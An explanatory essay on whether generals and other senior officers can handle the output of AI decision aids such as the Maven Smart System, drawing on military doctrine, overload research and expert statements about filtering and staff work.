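# Can senior officers cope with the volume of information that AI decision aids produce?

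## What do AI decision aids put in front of a senior officer?

An AI decision aid is software that uses AI to sort data, summarise, predict, rank or recommend, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces also call it an AI decision-support system. A senior officer here means a general or admiral, or a colonel or navy captain who commands a large formation or attends a war college. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) list projects in the United States, Russia, China and NATO, and find that commanders are among the most eager customers. Experts disagree about whether senior officers can keep up with the output. Some expect the tools to filter the information, and large staffs and long experience to help officers handle what remains. Others expect options, warnings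 and requests for approval to multiply faster than anyone can judge them.

### From the sensor to the commander

Commanders learn most of what they know about a battle second-hand. The U.S. Army's doctrine on information, *ADP 3-13* (2023), describes four levels, each built from the one before. Data are raw signals or observations, such as a radar return. Processing puts data in context to produce information, analysis refines information into knowledge, and human judgement turns knowledge into the understanding on which a commander acts. Suppose a drone films a crossroads. The footage is data. A count showing thirty vehicles where there were four yesterday is information. An analyst who recognises an armoured battalion moving up to attack has produced knowledge, and a general who concludes that the northern flank is in danger and that the reserve should move tonight has reached understanding.

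Different people do the work at each level. Analysts interpret images, intercepted signals and reports. Staff officers, who gather, check and condense information and prepare plans, combine the analysts' findings with what they know about fuel, ammunition, weather and their own units. The commander gets the result as briefings, maps and written summaries. The meaning of information can change as it moves up the levels. In the Army's example, a company commander takes an advancing enemy platoon for the front of the main attack, but the battalion commander, who has other reports, recognises it as a feint.

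Analysts at the lower end of this path have been overloaded for a long time. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than the available analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, has estimated that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Leaving footage unwatched might have cost lives, but it also limited how much generals had to read.

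### How a staff produces options

US Army headquarters use the military decision-making process to turn understanding into orders. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, lists seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course-of-action development, course-of-action analysis, comparison, approval and orders production. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out the mission. The staff work out what the mission demands and what stands in the way. They then sketch several courses of action, test each against the enemy's likely responses, and compare them. The commander accepts, changes or rejects their proposal, and the staff write the orders.

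The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* explains that, throughout the process, staff members look for information in their own fields and assess how it affects each option. Colonel Jason Adler, in an article that an Argentine defence university site reposted as *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, points out that the seven steps often need more time than a fast-moving operation allows, and that the staff then explore fewer enemy and friendly moves than they should. Staff hours have therefore limited the number of options a commander sees, much as the number of analysts limited the amount of footage.

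Air operations have a similar cap. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the 72-hour cycle in which American planners match hundreds of targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. The target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. One co-author watched General Tommy Franks repeatedly grow frustrated in 2003 because newly urgent targets had to wait three or four days. Software that reworked the schedule in minutes would remove the wait. It would also let a commander reconsider tomorrow's targets late into the evening, which was largely pointless under the old timetable.

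### What the software does, with Maven as the example

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining data and supporting targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and built the present system. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the system in 2020 and, after a poor start, made it central to its targeting by 2022. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report 20,000 active users in 2025, and licences at every combatant command (headquarters that run operations across a region or a function) by early 2026. CSIS puts the number of users nearer 80,000, but extrapolated this from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. American forces have since used Maven in the war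 against Iran.

Maven's first function is to combine data from many sources. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 separate sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. CSIS describes how Maven lays such feeds over one map. Analysts had previously moved between disconnected systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another.

Next, computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around a possible target, and a person confirms or corrects the label. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), by the American technology-policy group SCSP, describes computer vision as proven for detecting change against a known baseline across wide areas and for monitoring particular objects. Despite Maven's spread, American agencies still rely mostly on people to interpret imagery, according to SCSP.

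Once a user selects a detection, Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or artillery that could strike it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the full process, in which the software highlights images for intelligence analysts, sends their findings to the people who choose targets, passes the task to a firing unit and returns the case to analysts who examine the damage. In the Army version, Maven automatically sends the target details and fire orders to the artillery once a human has approved a strike.

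Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now let decision aids summarize information and answer questions typed in plain language. In Palantir's 2023 demonstration, an analyst typed questions about enemy forces and got back information and proposed courses of action. The scenario was hypothetical, and CSIS relied partly on such demonstrations and on Palantir's unpublished documents, so its account is better evidence of what the software can do than of what a general sees in practice.

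The same kind of model has entered the planning process. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), AI agents at the US Army Command and General Staff College draft running estimates, the assessments that each staff section keeps up to date, during the second step of planning. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes the college's use of language models when staff wargame courses of action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) add in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision-support systems can themselves generate, evaluate and rank options. At the end, software can draft the orders and situation reports, but approval stays with the commander.

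Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of an AI decision aid. It takes in data of every kind, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares the picture with others and connects directly to existing military systems. In their examples, what the user sees depends on rank. An air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft and of the units able to intercept them. A corps artillery officer gets threats in order of priority. For a combatant commander, the software would highlight unusual enemy behaviour, assess the risk and suggest ways to deter or reduce it. The list mixes present and prospective functions, and the commander's example requires far more of the software than the air defender's. Probasco, Toner and colleagues would scrutinise such forecasts more closely, because no model of human conflict is comparable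 to the physics used to predict a missile's path.

Senior officers already see some of the output directly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that several three- and four-star headquarters brief from Maven's live display instead of slides. With a live map, a general can keep asking for more information rather than seeing only what was put on a slide in advance.

### Data collected, products delivered, decisions required

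Arguments about overload often confuse three amounts: the raw data that sensors collect, the digested products that reach the officer, and the decisions that the officer must make. In a 2026 interview on Federal News Network, for example, the host, Terry Gerton, suggested that commanders have too much information because of all their sensors, drones and video feeds. Ian Kalin, chief executive of the military software firm TurbineOne, agreed, and then described tools for front-line soldiers who are "already overwhelmed with the data". Those soldiers may well be overwhelmed, but a general with several hundred staff in between does not watch the feeds, so the number of cameras over the battlefield is a poor guide to how much information the general must handle.

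The number of reports reaching a commander can fall while the volume of video and the number of decisions rise, as an invented example shows. A corps commander has five hours a day for reading and deciding. Before the AI decision aid arrives, drones collect 1,000 hours of video a day, most of it unwatched, and the staff send up 40 reports and six matters for decision. Afterwards, there are more drones, and software scans everything they film. The software merges overlapping reports, so only 12 reach the commander. But it also finds more targets, and 24 of the resulting strikes need the commander's personal approval. Faster planning also brings six proposals to change the next day's operations, on top of the original six decisions.

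| One day for an imaginary corps commander | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Video collected | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Reports that reach the commander | 40 | 12 |
| Reading time, at three minutes a report | 120 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Decisions for the commander | 6 | 36 |
| Average time left for each decision | 30 minutes | about 7 minutes |

Collection has increased fivefold and reading has fallen by more than two-thirds, but each decision gets only a quarter of the time it had. Someone who counted only reports would conclude that the aid had reduced the commander's workload. In this case, the time for each decision depends as much on who has the authority to approve strikes as on what the aid can detect. If a deputy may approve the 24 strikes, the commander has 12 decisions left and 22 minutes for each.

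Published arguments tend to focus on one of these amounts. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a US Army War College article, presents AI as a way to condense data, which concerns the amount of products. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, focuses on decisions. It argues that the tools increase the pace and scale of decisions and determine which options exist before a human looks at them. Both accounts can be true of the same headquarters because they describe different amounts.

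Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. This goal is for firing units, and no general would make those decisions alone. One person approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. How much this would add to senior officers' decisions depends on how many cases the rules refer to them.

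### Overload, workload, awareness and coping

Information overload occurs when further information makes a person's decisions slower or worse because they cannot process it in the time available. A large volume of information is therefore not overload by itself. The imaginary commander with seven minutes for each decision, for example, might not be overloaded if most of the 36 decisions are simple.

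Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, with physical signs such as heart rate, or by giving people a second task and measuring how much their performance on it drops. Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers usually test it by asking people questions during a simulation. Workload and situation awareness can fall together. For example, an officer who reads a dozen clear summaries instead of 40 disorganized reports may find the work easier but know less about what the summaries left out.

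A senior officer copes with a rising volume of information when decisions stay accurate and timely and the officer still understands the grounds for them. Feeling in control is not enough. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe one way an officer could lose that understanding without noticing. Officers learn, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they receive, but too much information and constant time pressure already make this hard. An AI decision aid could make checking easier, but it could also lead everyone to believe that the system has already checked everything.

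### A commander's task and an analyst's

Much of the available evidence comes from people who are not senior officers and who do a different kind of work. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data or computing power often helps to find it. Identifying a type of vehicle is a puzzle, and an analyst who doubts the software can go back to the image. More data may not settle a mystery, such as what the enemy intends. Even the outcome can be a misleading guide to whether a decision was right, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available. Pfaff argues that AI moves the staff's effort from assembling the picture to judging what it means. If so, the work left to people looks more like the commander's work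 than it used to.

The commander also has more kinds of information to weigh than a drone crew does. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists the numbers, condition, locations and supplies of friendly and enemy forces, along with geography, weather, delays and the social and political setting. A drone crew watches a narrow scene, often for hours, and has to notice when something changes. A commander of thousands moves between unrelated problems, many of which will unfold over days. The commander can ask a question, send the staff away for more work or delegate the matter, all of which crews have much less freedom to do.

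Because of these differences, evidence that drone operators miss things on a crowded screen may exaggerate the danger to a general, who has staff between the screen and the decision. Evidence that analysts work well with AI summaries may understate that danger. Probasco, Toner and colleagues consider a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. They conclude that it would be irresponsible to give the same tool to a senior operational commander, who lacks the background to spot a missed indicator or an invented fact. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another.

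Some findings should still apply to senior officers, who also have limited attention and memory and can tire. A study's relevance probably depends more on whether the tasks are similar than on whether the ranks are. A general who spends an hour approving individual strikes from a ranked list is doing something close to a targeting officer's job. Studies of targeting officers are therefore much more relevant to that work than to choosing between two plans for the following week.

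## When does more information make a command decision worse?

People can attend closely to very little at once. An officer can't read the first report about a ford while reading a ninth report about a bridge. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, is also small. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its size at seven items, give or take two. A screen that keeps old reports in view eases the strain on memory somewhat, but somebody still has to work out what the reports mean together.

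*A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) reviewed 97 articles on overload from accounting, marketing, information systems and organisation research. By the classic definition in that literature, a person is overloaded when a task requires more information processing than they have the capacity to do. In the simplest case, an officer with T minutes to read n reports, each taking t minutes, is overloaded when n × t is greater than T. The imaginary corps commander with five hours a day would need six hours to read 120 reports at three minutes each, before deciding anything. In practice, two reports that contradict each other take longer than two that agree, and some researchers think that dealing with a fairly heavy load raises a person's capacity, up to a point.

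Overload can also narrow people's thinking. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but no instrument showed the operators either fact. Hundreds of alarms and warnings went off in a very short time. The operators coped by concentrating on a few explanations, all of them wrong, and ignoring whatever did not fit. A commander who handles a flood of reports the same way may make a quick, confident decision based on a wrong explanation.

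### The inverted-U curve

In 1967 the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed that decisions improve with information up to a point and then get worse, so a graph of accuracy against the amount of information looks like an upside-down U. An officer with no reports is guessing, and the first few reports rule out the worst guesses. Past the peak, more reports confuse the officer and make it harder to set priorities and remember earlier reports.

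In some experiments, decisions improve and then worsen as people receive more information. In others, they worsen steadily or don't change, possibly because load depends on how varied or repetitive the items are as well as on their number. Eppler and Mengis therefore seem to overstate the evidence when they call the curve controversial but "finally confirmed". Most of the work they review also concerns shoppers, accountants and managers rather than military commanders.

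Overload sets in at different points for different people. In an experiment that Chewning and Harrell published in 1990, people predicted whether a firm was heading for financial distress from four, six or eight indicators. About a third showed signs of overload: they left some indicators unused and their judgements became less consistent. A headquarters that set one limit on reports for all its officers would therefore give some too few and others too many.

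Writers on overload often link this curve to an older one. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a paper on decision support in industry, traces the inverted U to the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908, which relates performance to arousal. Cummings and colleagues redraw that law with workload on the horizontal axis. But workload is not the same as the amount of information. An officer whose radios have failed may be working extremely hard with almost no information, and more reports would help.

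### What moves the peak

Time pressure probably matters most. Hahn and colleagues found that without time pressure, decisions kept improving as people received more information. Under time pressure, decisions improved at first and then got worse. This fits the inequality above, because people can handle fewer reports when they have less time.

The quality of the information matters too. In the research that Eppler and Mengis review, novelty, ambiguity, uncertainty and complexity count as part of the load. Ten routine fuel returns may take an officer less effort than one ambiguous report that an enemy brigade has disappeared.

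The effect also depends on whether the extra information describes existing options or adds new ones. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) summarises consumer research showing that more detail about each product can help people choose, while more products can make the choice harder. People tend to put off deciding when the choice is hard, especially if each product is better in some respects and worse in others. If commanders behave like shoppers, a fuel estimate for each of three courses of action could make the best one obvious, while a fourth course of action with its own advantages could delay the order. The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which experts filtered large amounts of information better than novices, which supports the argument, made by some defenders of senior officers, that experience helps them cope.

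The format of information can raise or lower the load even when the volume stays the same. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) draws on studies of digital overload to argue that difficulty depends partly on how an interface structures and orders information. But simplifying a display can also remove detail that users need. In preliminary tests that Cummings and colleagues describe, military personnel matched missiles to missions. They agreed that a detailed display caused too much work. A more graphical display, with an algorithm that narrowed the choices, reduced the work but left them feeling that they lacked the detail to understand the problem completely. That matters because coping with information includes understanding the grounds for a decision.

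### More reports about the same targets

Marusich and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of information volume in a simulated command task. Players sent out four units to find and capture "high-value targets" on a map of 14 by 14 squares. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and short text reports gave its supposed position. Each report had a 50 per cent chance of being right, and wrong reports were off by one square, horizontally or vertically. Twenty-four civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory each played three rounds of 18 targets, one with a single report per target, one with five and one with nine.

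All the reports were relevant, and the extra ones were worth having. After one report of a target at C7, a player should give C7 a 50 per cent chance. A second report of C7 raises that to 80 per cent, if the reports are independent and errors are equally likely in all four directions. If the second report puts the target at C9 instead, the target must be at C8, the only square next to both. The reports stayed on the screen, so players did not have to memorise them.

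The players still did not capture targets measurably faster with more reports. They took an average of 19.05 seconds with one report, 21.10 seconds with five and 21.14 seconds with nine, and the differences were not statistically significant. Marusich and colleagues then ran the same reports through an "ideal observer", a program that combined them perfectly. The program was much faster with five reports than with one, and showed signs of diminishing returns between five and nine. The additional reports therefore contained useful information that the players could not use in time.

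The players' performance stayed roughly flat, so this result differs from the falling side of the inverted U. With only 24 players, though, the experiment could have missed a modest gain or loss. The players also worked in favorable conditions, with training, a clear goal and no irrelevant reports to discard. A real headquarters offers few of these advantages, although it has more people to share the reading.

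The ideal observer was, in effect, a simple decision aid. A commander with such a program would see one best estimate of each target's position instead of nine reports, but would then find it difficult to know how far to trust the estimate.

### Seeing a partner's information

In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues gave each player a partner and varied what the players knew about the reliability of their sources. The players were 28 pairs of volunteers aged 18 to 31 from a psychology department's subject pool. In each pair, an "intelligence officer" read the reports and marked likely targets on the map, and an "operations officer" sent units to capture them. In some pairs, each player saw only the information for their own role, while in the others both players saw everything.

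Full sharing made no significant difference to the speed of capture, but it lowered the players' ratings of their own situation awareness from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale, and their trust in their partners from 3.76 to 3.42. Marusich and colleagues suggest that players who could see the raw reports began to second-guess the partner whose job was to read them. In some of these pairs, the operations officer acted well before the intelligence officer on some targets and long after on others. The rounds in which this timing varied most also had the slowest captures. Doing a partner's job seems to have saved time on a few targets but lost time on many more.

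The drop in awareness is hard to interpret because the players rated themselves on a questionnaire after each round, and nobody tested what they knew. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may have measured confidence instead. Players who saw more information may have become more conscious of what they were missing, which would be a healthy reaction in a commander.

The labels on the sources had a clearer effect. One source was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Pairs took 11.20 seconds per target when the screen labelled the sources correctly, 13.24 seconds when it gave no labels and 16.97 seconds when it swapped them. Pairs were significantly slower with swapped labels than with correct labels or none, but the difference between correct labels and no labels was not significant. AI decision aids that attach a confidence score to each detection create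 a similar risk, because a misleading score could be worse than no score.

A general who opens the live Maven map before the staff brief it is in a similar position to the operations officer who could read the intelligence reports. The general can check the staff's work and may be tempted to redo it. But trust may hold up better in a headquarters where people have trained together for months than between two volunteers in a laboratory.

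### More things to control

Performance drops more clearly when people have more things to control than when they receive extra reports about one target, which don't add to the number of decisions. Cummings and colleagues report an experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were both significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived every two minutes or every four. The operators gave only high-level instructions, so automating the flying had not removed the limit on how many missiles they could supervise well. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

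According to Cummings and colleagues, the point at which people become saturated is hard to predict and depends on the task, the level of automation, the pace of operations, training and experience. Sixteen is therefore not a general rule. The missile result is more relevant to a commander who must personally approve one strike after another than to a corps commander with 16 subordinate units, each of which has its own commander and staff.

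Better information can also lead commanders to make decisions that belong to their subordinates. In the 2000s the US military pursued "network-centric warfare", linking sensors, commanders and weapons so that everyone shared the same picture. Observers reported that commanders with detailed live information had started to micromanage. Cerar (2011), in *Examining the Impact of Increasing Location-Based Information Fidelity on Command Center Decision-Making*, pointed out that nobody had tested this claim empirically, and set out to do so at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

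Cerar worked with REACT, a local volunteer group that provides emergency support at parades, races and concerts. One volunteer sits in a trailer and directs the others by radio, sometimes while monitoring seven channels. Cerar first observed the group at seven events. The commanders insisted that volunteers in the field make their own decisions, and mostly let them. But the commanders often did not know where their people were. At one event, a coordinator gave the wrong time for a road closure, and the commander found out only by asking a volunteer who was there.

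In Cerar's experiment, 20 graduate students each took the commander's role in two simulated 20-minute events. They directed seven field agents, all played over the radio by one researcher. In both events the students had the radio, a written brief and a paper map, and in one they also had a large live map of the agents' positions. Cerar varied the order to separate the effect of the live map from that of practice.

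The live map may increase micromanagement, but it also improved situation awareness, and the students performed better with it when their workload was very low or very high. Early observations after REACT installed the system supported these findings. The evidence for micromanagement is tentative and comes from students and volunteers who had no military chain of command. Intervention is also not always a mistake, as REACT's commanders deliberately gave more guidance to inexperienced volunteers.

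A live map can make it easier for a commander to see where everyone is, which can also prompt the commander to correct more of them. Suppose the imaginary corps commander uses the map to question ten battalion movements a day. At three minutes each, the questions take up half an hour that the staff had set aside for something else. A count of the reports and requests sent to the commander would not include these questions, because they come from the commander.

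### The same data on a better display

The US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after the cruiser USS Vincennes accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner. In early simulations, experienced officers made ordinary errors of memory on equipment they used regularly. They confused track 7003 with track 7033 (a track is a ship or aircraft that the sensors are following), remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or attributed one aircraft's behaviour to another. Some stuck to their first judgement of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

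Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe the display that the programme developed in response. It presented data that the ship's systems already held, much of it as pictures. They decided that it should not filter the data or automate the decision. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, along with the weapon ranges of the aircraft and the ship. Another showed the planned responses and the best time for each. A further panel listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it.

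Eight expert teams tried an early version of the new display in a simulator. The tests focused on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who work as a pair in the ship's combat information centre. Every team played four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with aircraft and ships whose intentions were often unclear. They had the new display alongside their usual equipment in two scenarios and the usual equipment alone in the other two.

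| Measure | Effect of the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings and other provocative actions | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |

The number of warnings did not change, which is encouraging because a display that made everything look dangerous would probably have produced more provocative actions as well as more defensive ones. The teams also had less need to ask one another about an aircraft's speed, height or identity, which left them more time for other matters.

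Morrison and colleagues conclude that the display improved awareness and lowered workload. The evidence for awareness is fairly direct, because five independent experts had judged which contacts were critical. They report no workload scores, and instead infer the lower workload from reduced conversation and better results. They also do not count how often officers confused tracks or misremembered heights, so it is unclear whether the display prevented the errors that had inspired it. They could not work out which panels had helped, because they had only eight teams.

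The officers nevertheless did better with an additional display. This is hard to explain if volume alone determines overload, but much easier if the usual equipment had forced them to remember and combine things that a picture could show. Morrison and colleagues acknowledged in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998) that much remained to be learned about designing such systems and training people to use them. The programme's last phase, which Johnston, Paris and Smith describe in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, aimed to combine decision support with training.

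### From a ship to a general's headquarters

The TADMUS commanding officers are the closest to senior officers in these experiments, but they had to identify aircraft near a single ship within minutes. Marusich's players had seconds. A general often has time to delegate a problem or ask the staff for more work. None of the experiments allowed that time, so they probably exaggerate how hard slow decisions are at high rank, and are more comparable to the rapid approval of strikes.

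These studies also predate large language models. The officers and students read short messages and simple symbols, and had no software that could condense a hundred pages into one. A good summary would leave officers less to read, but a poor one could mislead them in the same way as the swapped reliability labels. Trials of current tools, covered in a later section, are a better guide to how often each happens.

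Research from 2026 has begun to include AI, but neither of the two studies described here repeats the Marusich or TADMUS experiments with officers. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compares a language-model assistant with graphical decision support in industrial tasks, at higher and lower information loads. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026) uses AI agents in place of human applicants in a simulation of choosing a college, partly because the experiment would be hard to run with real people. The researchers can control exactly what each agent sees and interview it after every step. However, an agent does not have a human's working memory or get tired, so its failures are weak evidence of a human commander's limits.

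This research gives senior officers most reason to worry about times when many decisions arrive together. Hahn's participants kept benefiting from more information when they had time to use it, and the missile operators managed 12 missiles better than 16. A general could therefore cope well with a large volume of AI output for most of a campaign but become overloaded when an enemy attack brings 20 requests for approval in an hour.

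## Why do some experts say senior officers can cope?

The more hopeful experts say that software will condense what AI decision aids produce, that staffs will share the work, that experience tells officers what to ignore, or that armies have coped with sharp increases in information before. Few experts claim that a general can absorb everything the aids produce. The hopeful ones include serving commanders, retired generals, academics and an intelligence agency. They were answering different questions and most of them attached conditions, so they do not share a single position.

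### AI condenses the flow

Some experts argue that a commander needs only a small part of what sensors and units report, and that software can filter out the rest faster than people can. If both claims are true, a commander who sees only what the software selects can keep up even as the volume of reports grows.

Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands the US Army's 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force, made a version of this case in February 2026. He and Brigadier General Steven Carpenter were briefing reporters on Dynamic Front, an exercise in which 23 NATO nations practised coordinating long-range fire across five countries. In the transcript, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026), Carpenter says that his forces must be able to find, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets a day, or about one every 58 seconds, while stopping 600 to 1,200 incoming missiles and drones. Pickler called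 this "beyond the human scope" and said that no headquarters could hold enough people to process all the data, so he proposed using AI and automation.

Pickler was talking about the people who process targets, not about generals. He said they cannot manage without AI, which is a weaker claim than saying commanders will manage with it. The Army has also chosen part of the workload. Carpenter based the number of incoming missiles and drones on Russia's attacks on Ukraine, but he described the 1,500 targets as a goal that would give NATO dominance over an enemy.

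Pickler's team was still developing the software, and people checked its work at several steps. He hoped it would eventually agree with a room of analysts on 90 to 95 of every 100 sets of targets. If the same rate held for 1,500 single targets a day, somebody would have 75 to 150 disagreements to settle. The analysts and the software could also agree and both be wrong, for example by mistaking the same decoy for a missile launcher.

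The news site Dagens reported that soldiers tested the system during Dynamic Front. The Army's transcript gives this less support, because Carpenter says that his command experiments in other exercises, and Pickler looks forward to testing the system the following year. So Dynamic Front is good evidence of what officers expect from AI, but not of how well the software filters information. Dagens also quotes Pickler as saying that the software saves months rather than seconds, because it can connect shipping movements, power cuts and supply deliveries across thousands of reports. The transcript does not include this remark. If his claim is right, the software would help with the limits of human memory as well as the shortage of time.

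Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who studies the war in Ukraine. She expects AI to reduce mental strain because nobody would have to manually track 600 objects on one screen. Her example fits a targeting officer much better than a general.

Admiral Brad Cooper's statements are more directly relevant because, as head of US Central Command, he commanded American forces in the war against Iran. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that "our leaders can cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster. At a Pentagon briefing a month later, which Iran Watch transcribed as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), he praised the teams who used AI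 every day for this purpose. Both times he added that humans stayed in charge of decisions.

Cooper knows what his headquarters used the tools for, so his account of that deserves weight. But he was speaking in public about a campaign he was still running, and he gave no figures on accuracy. A commander who sees only the information left after the tools have sifted it also can't easily know what they removed.

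Sorin Adam Matei and Kyle Reed explain in more detail how a filter could work in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, the Army War College article on condensing data. They describe a process that the retired French general Gilles Desclaux designed with two colleagues:

1. The commander and staff choose three to five "critical information requirements", the questions whose answers are most likely to affect a decision.
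2. Software gathers video, reports and public information, and splits each question into parts.
3. Simple rules raise an alert for something definite, such as a damaged bridge. People work with the software on harder matters, such as a change in the enemy's posture.
4. All the alerts go to one screen, where the commander and staff review the evidence and adjust the settings if the alerts are poor.

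In Matei and Reed's example, a battalion commander who would have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges instead gets one message that the main supply route is compromised, with a recommendation to use another within four hours. One of the few measurements they cite comes from a simulation by engineering students at West Point, in which AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. This result doesn't show whether the aids kept the right reports when filtering.

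James Mingus, a retired general and former vice chief of staff of the US Army, wrote an article with Major Zak Daker for West Point's Modern War Institute. Their rough guess is that leaders have spent 80 per cent of their time processing data and information, and they want AI to reverse the proportions so that leaders spend 80 per cent on understanding. They say this depends on leaders checking the software's output, knowing how it fails and being able to override it. They also want software to wargame hundreds of courses of action, which would help a commander only if a person or another program then narrowed them down.

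The main weakness of the filtering argument is that whoever sets the filter decides what the commander never sees. Suppose a commander's critical questions concern bridges, the enemy's reserve and ammunition. A filter based on those questions would remove a report that families are leaving a border town, even if it were the earliest sign of an attack. The short message about the supply route may also omit what the commander would most want to know, such as two of the 40 reports describing enemy engineers starting to repair a bridge.

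Some supporters of military AI acknowledge its limits. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, writes in an essay for the website about:intel that AI will draw poor conclusions where wider context is essential or the past is a bad guide to the future. Many of a general's problems are of this kind. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, expects engineers to eliminate invented answers eventually but thinks bad data will always be a problem. In MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), he says trained people are the best means of catching it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that armed forces generally lack tools to detect AI failures automatically, and that image classifiers can be wrong even when their confidence scores are high. A filter therefore needs people who know the subject and have time to check it, and the time they spend has to be counted against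 the filter's benefits.

Human staffs also filter information. *War, PowerPoint, and hypnotised chickens*, a study of a military staff, argues that standards and templates encourage officers to see war as a management problem with one best solution. The fair comparison is therefore between two imperfect filters. A commander can question a staff officer and learn over the years who exaggerates. To check software, the staff could read a random sample of the reports it discards. If it discards 3,000 a day, and officers find two in a sample of 100 that the commander should have seen, it is probably discarding about 60 such reports a day. None of the people who make the filtering argument here gives a figure like this.

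### The headquarters does the reading

Commanders have always had staffs to read for them, and deputies and subordinate commanders to make many of the decisions. Some experts therefore look at how much the whole headquarters can process, rather than one general, and argue that senior officers can cope as long as the headquarters can.

War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* states the first premise, that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the data needed to understand what is possible. The podcast episode *Lessons From the Watch Floor for the AI Era* (Marquita and Wiley, 2026) gives an example. Jason Marquita, an Army veteran, served in a situation room in Kabul and on the Pentagon's round-the-clock watch floor, where officers cut a constant flood of reports to the few things a commander needed to know. He and Wiley discuss how much of this sorting AI could take over and where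 people remain essential.

Sjøgren (2022) interviewed 30 former and current NATO commanders and senior staff officers for *What Military Commanders do and how they do it*. He found a clear division of labour, in which the staff run the planning process and the commander makes the key decisions. This supports the idea that a general does not need to follow everything. But he also found that a staff left to itself tends to become mechanical, pursuing control and optimisation and producing textbook answers that an enemy can predict. A commander therefore has to know enough about the staff's work to redirect it before it is finished.

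Senior officers can delegate to subordinate commanders as well as to their staff. Under mission command, the US Army's approach to decentralised decisions, a commander states the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, pushed war beyond the speed of human thought. He argues that the commander's stated intent, knowledge of AI and military education would then decide who wins. On this view, senior officers would do their most important thinking before the fighting started. Lacey does not claim that they could follow the battle as it happened.

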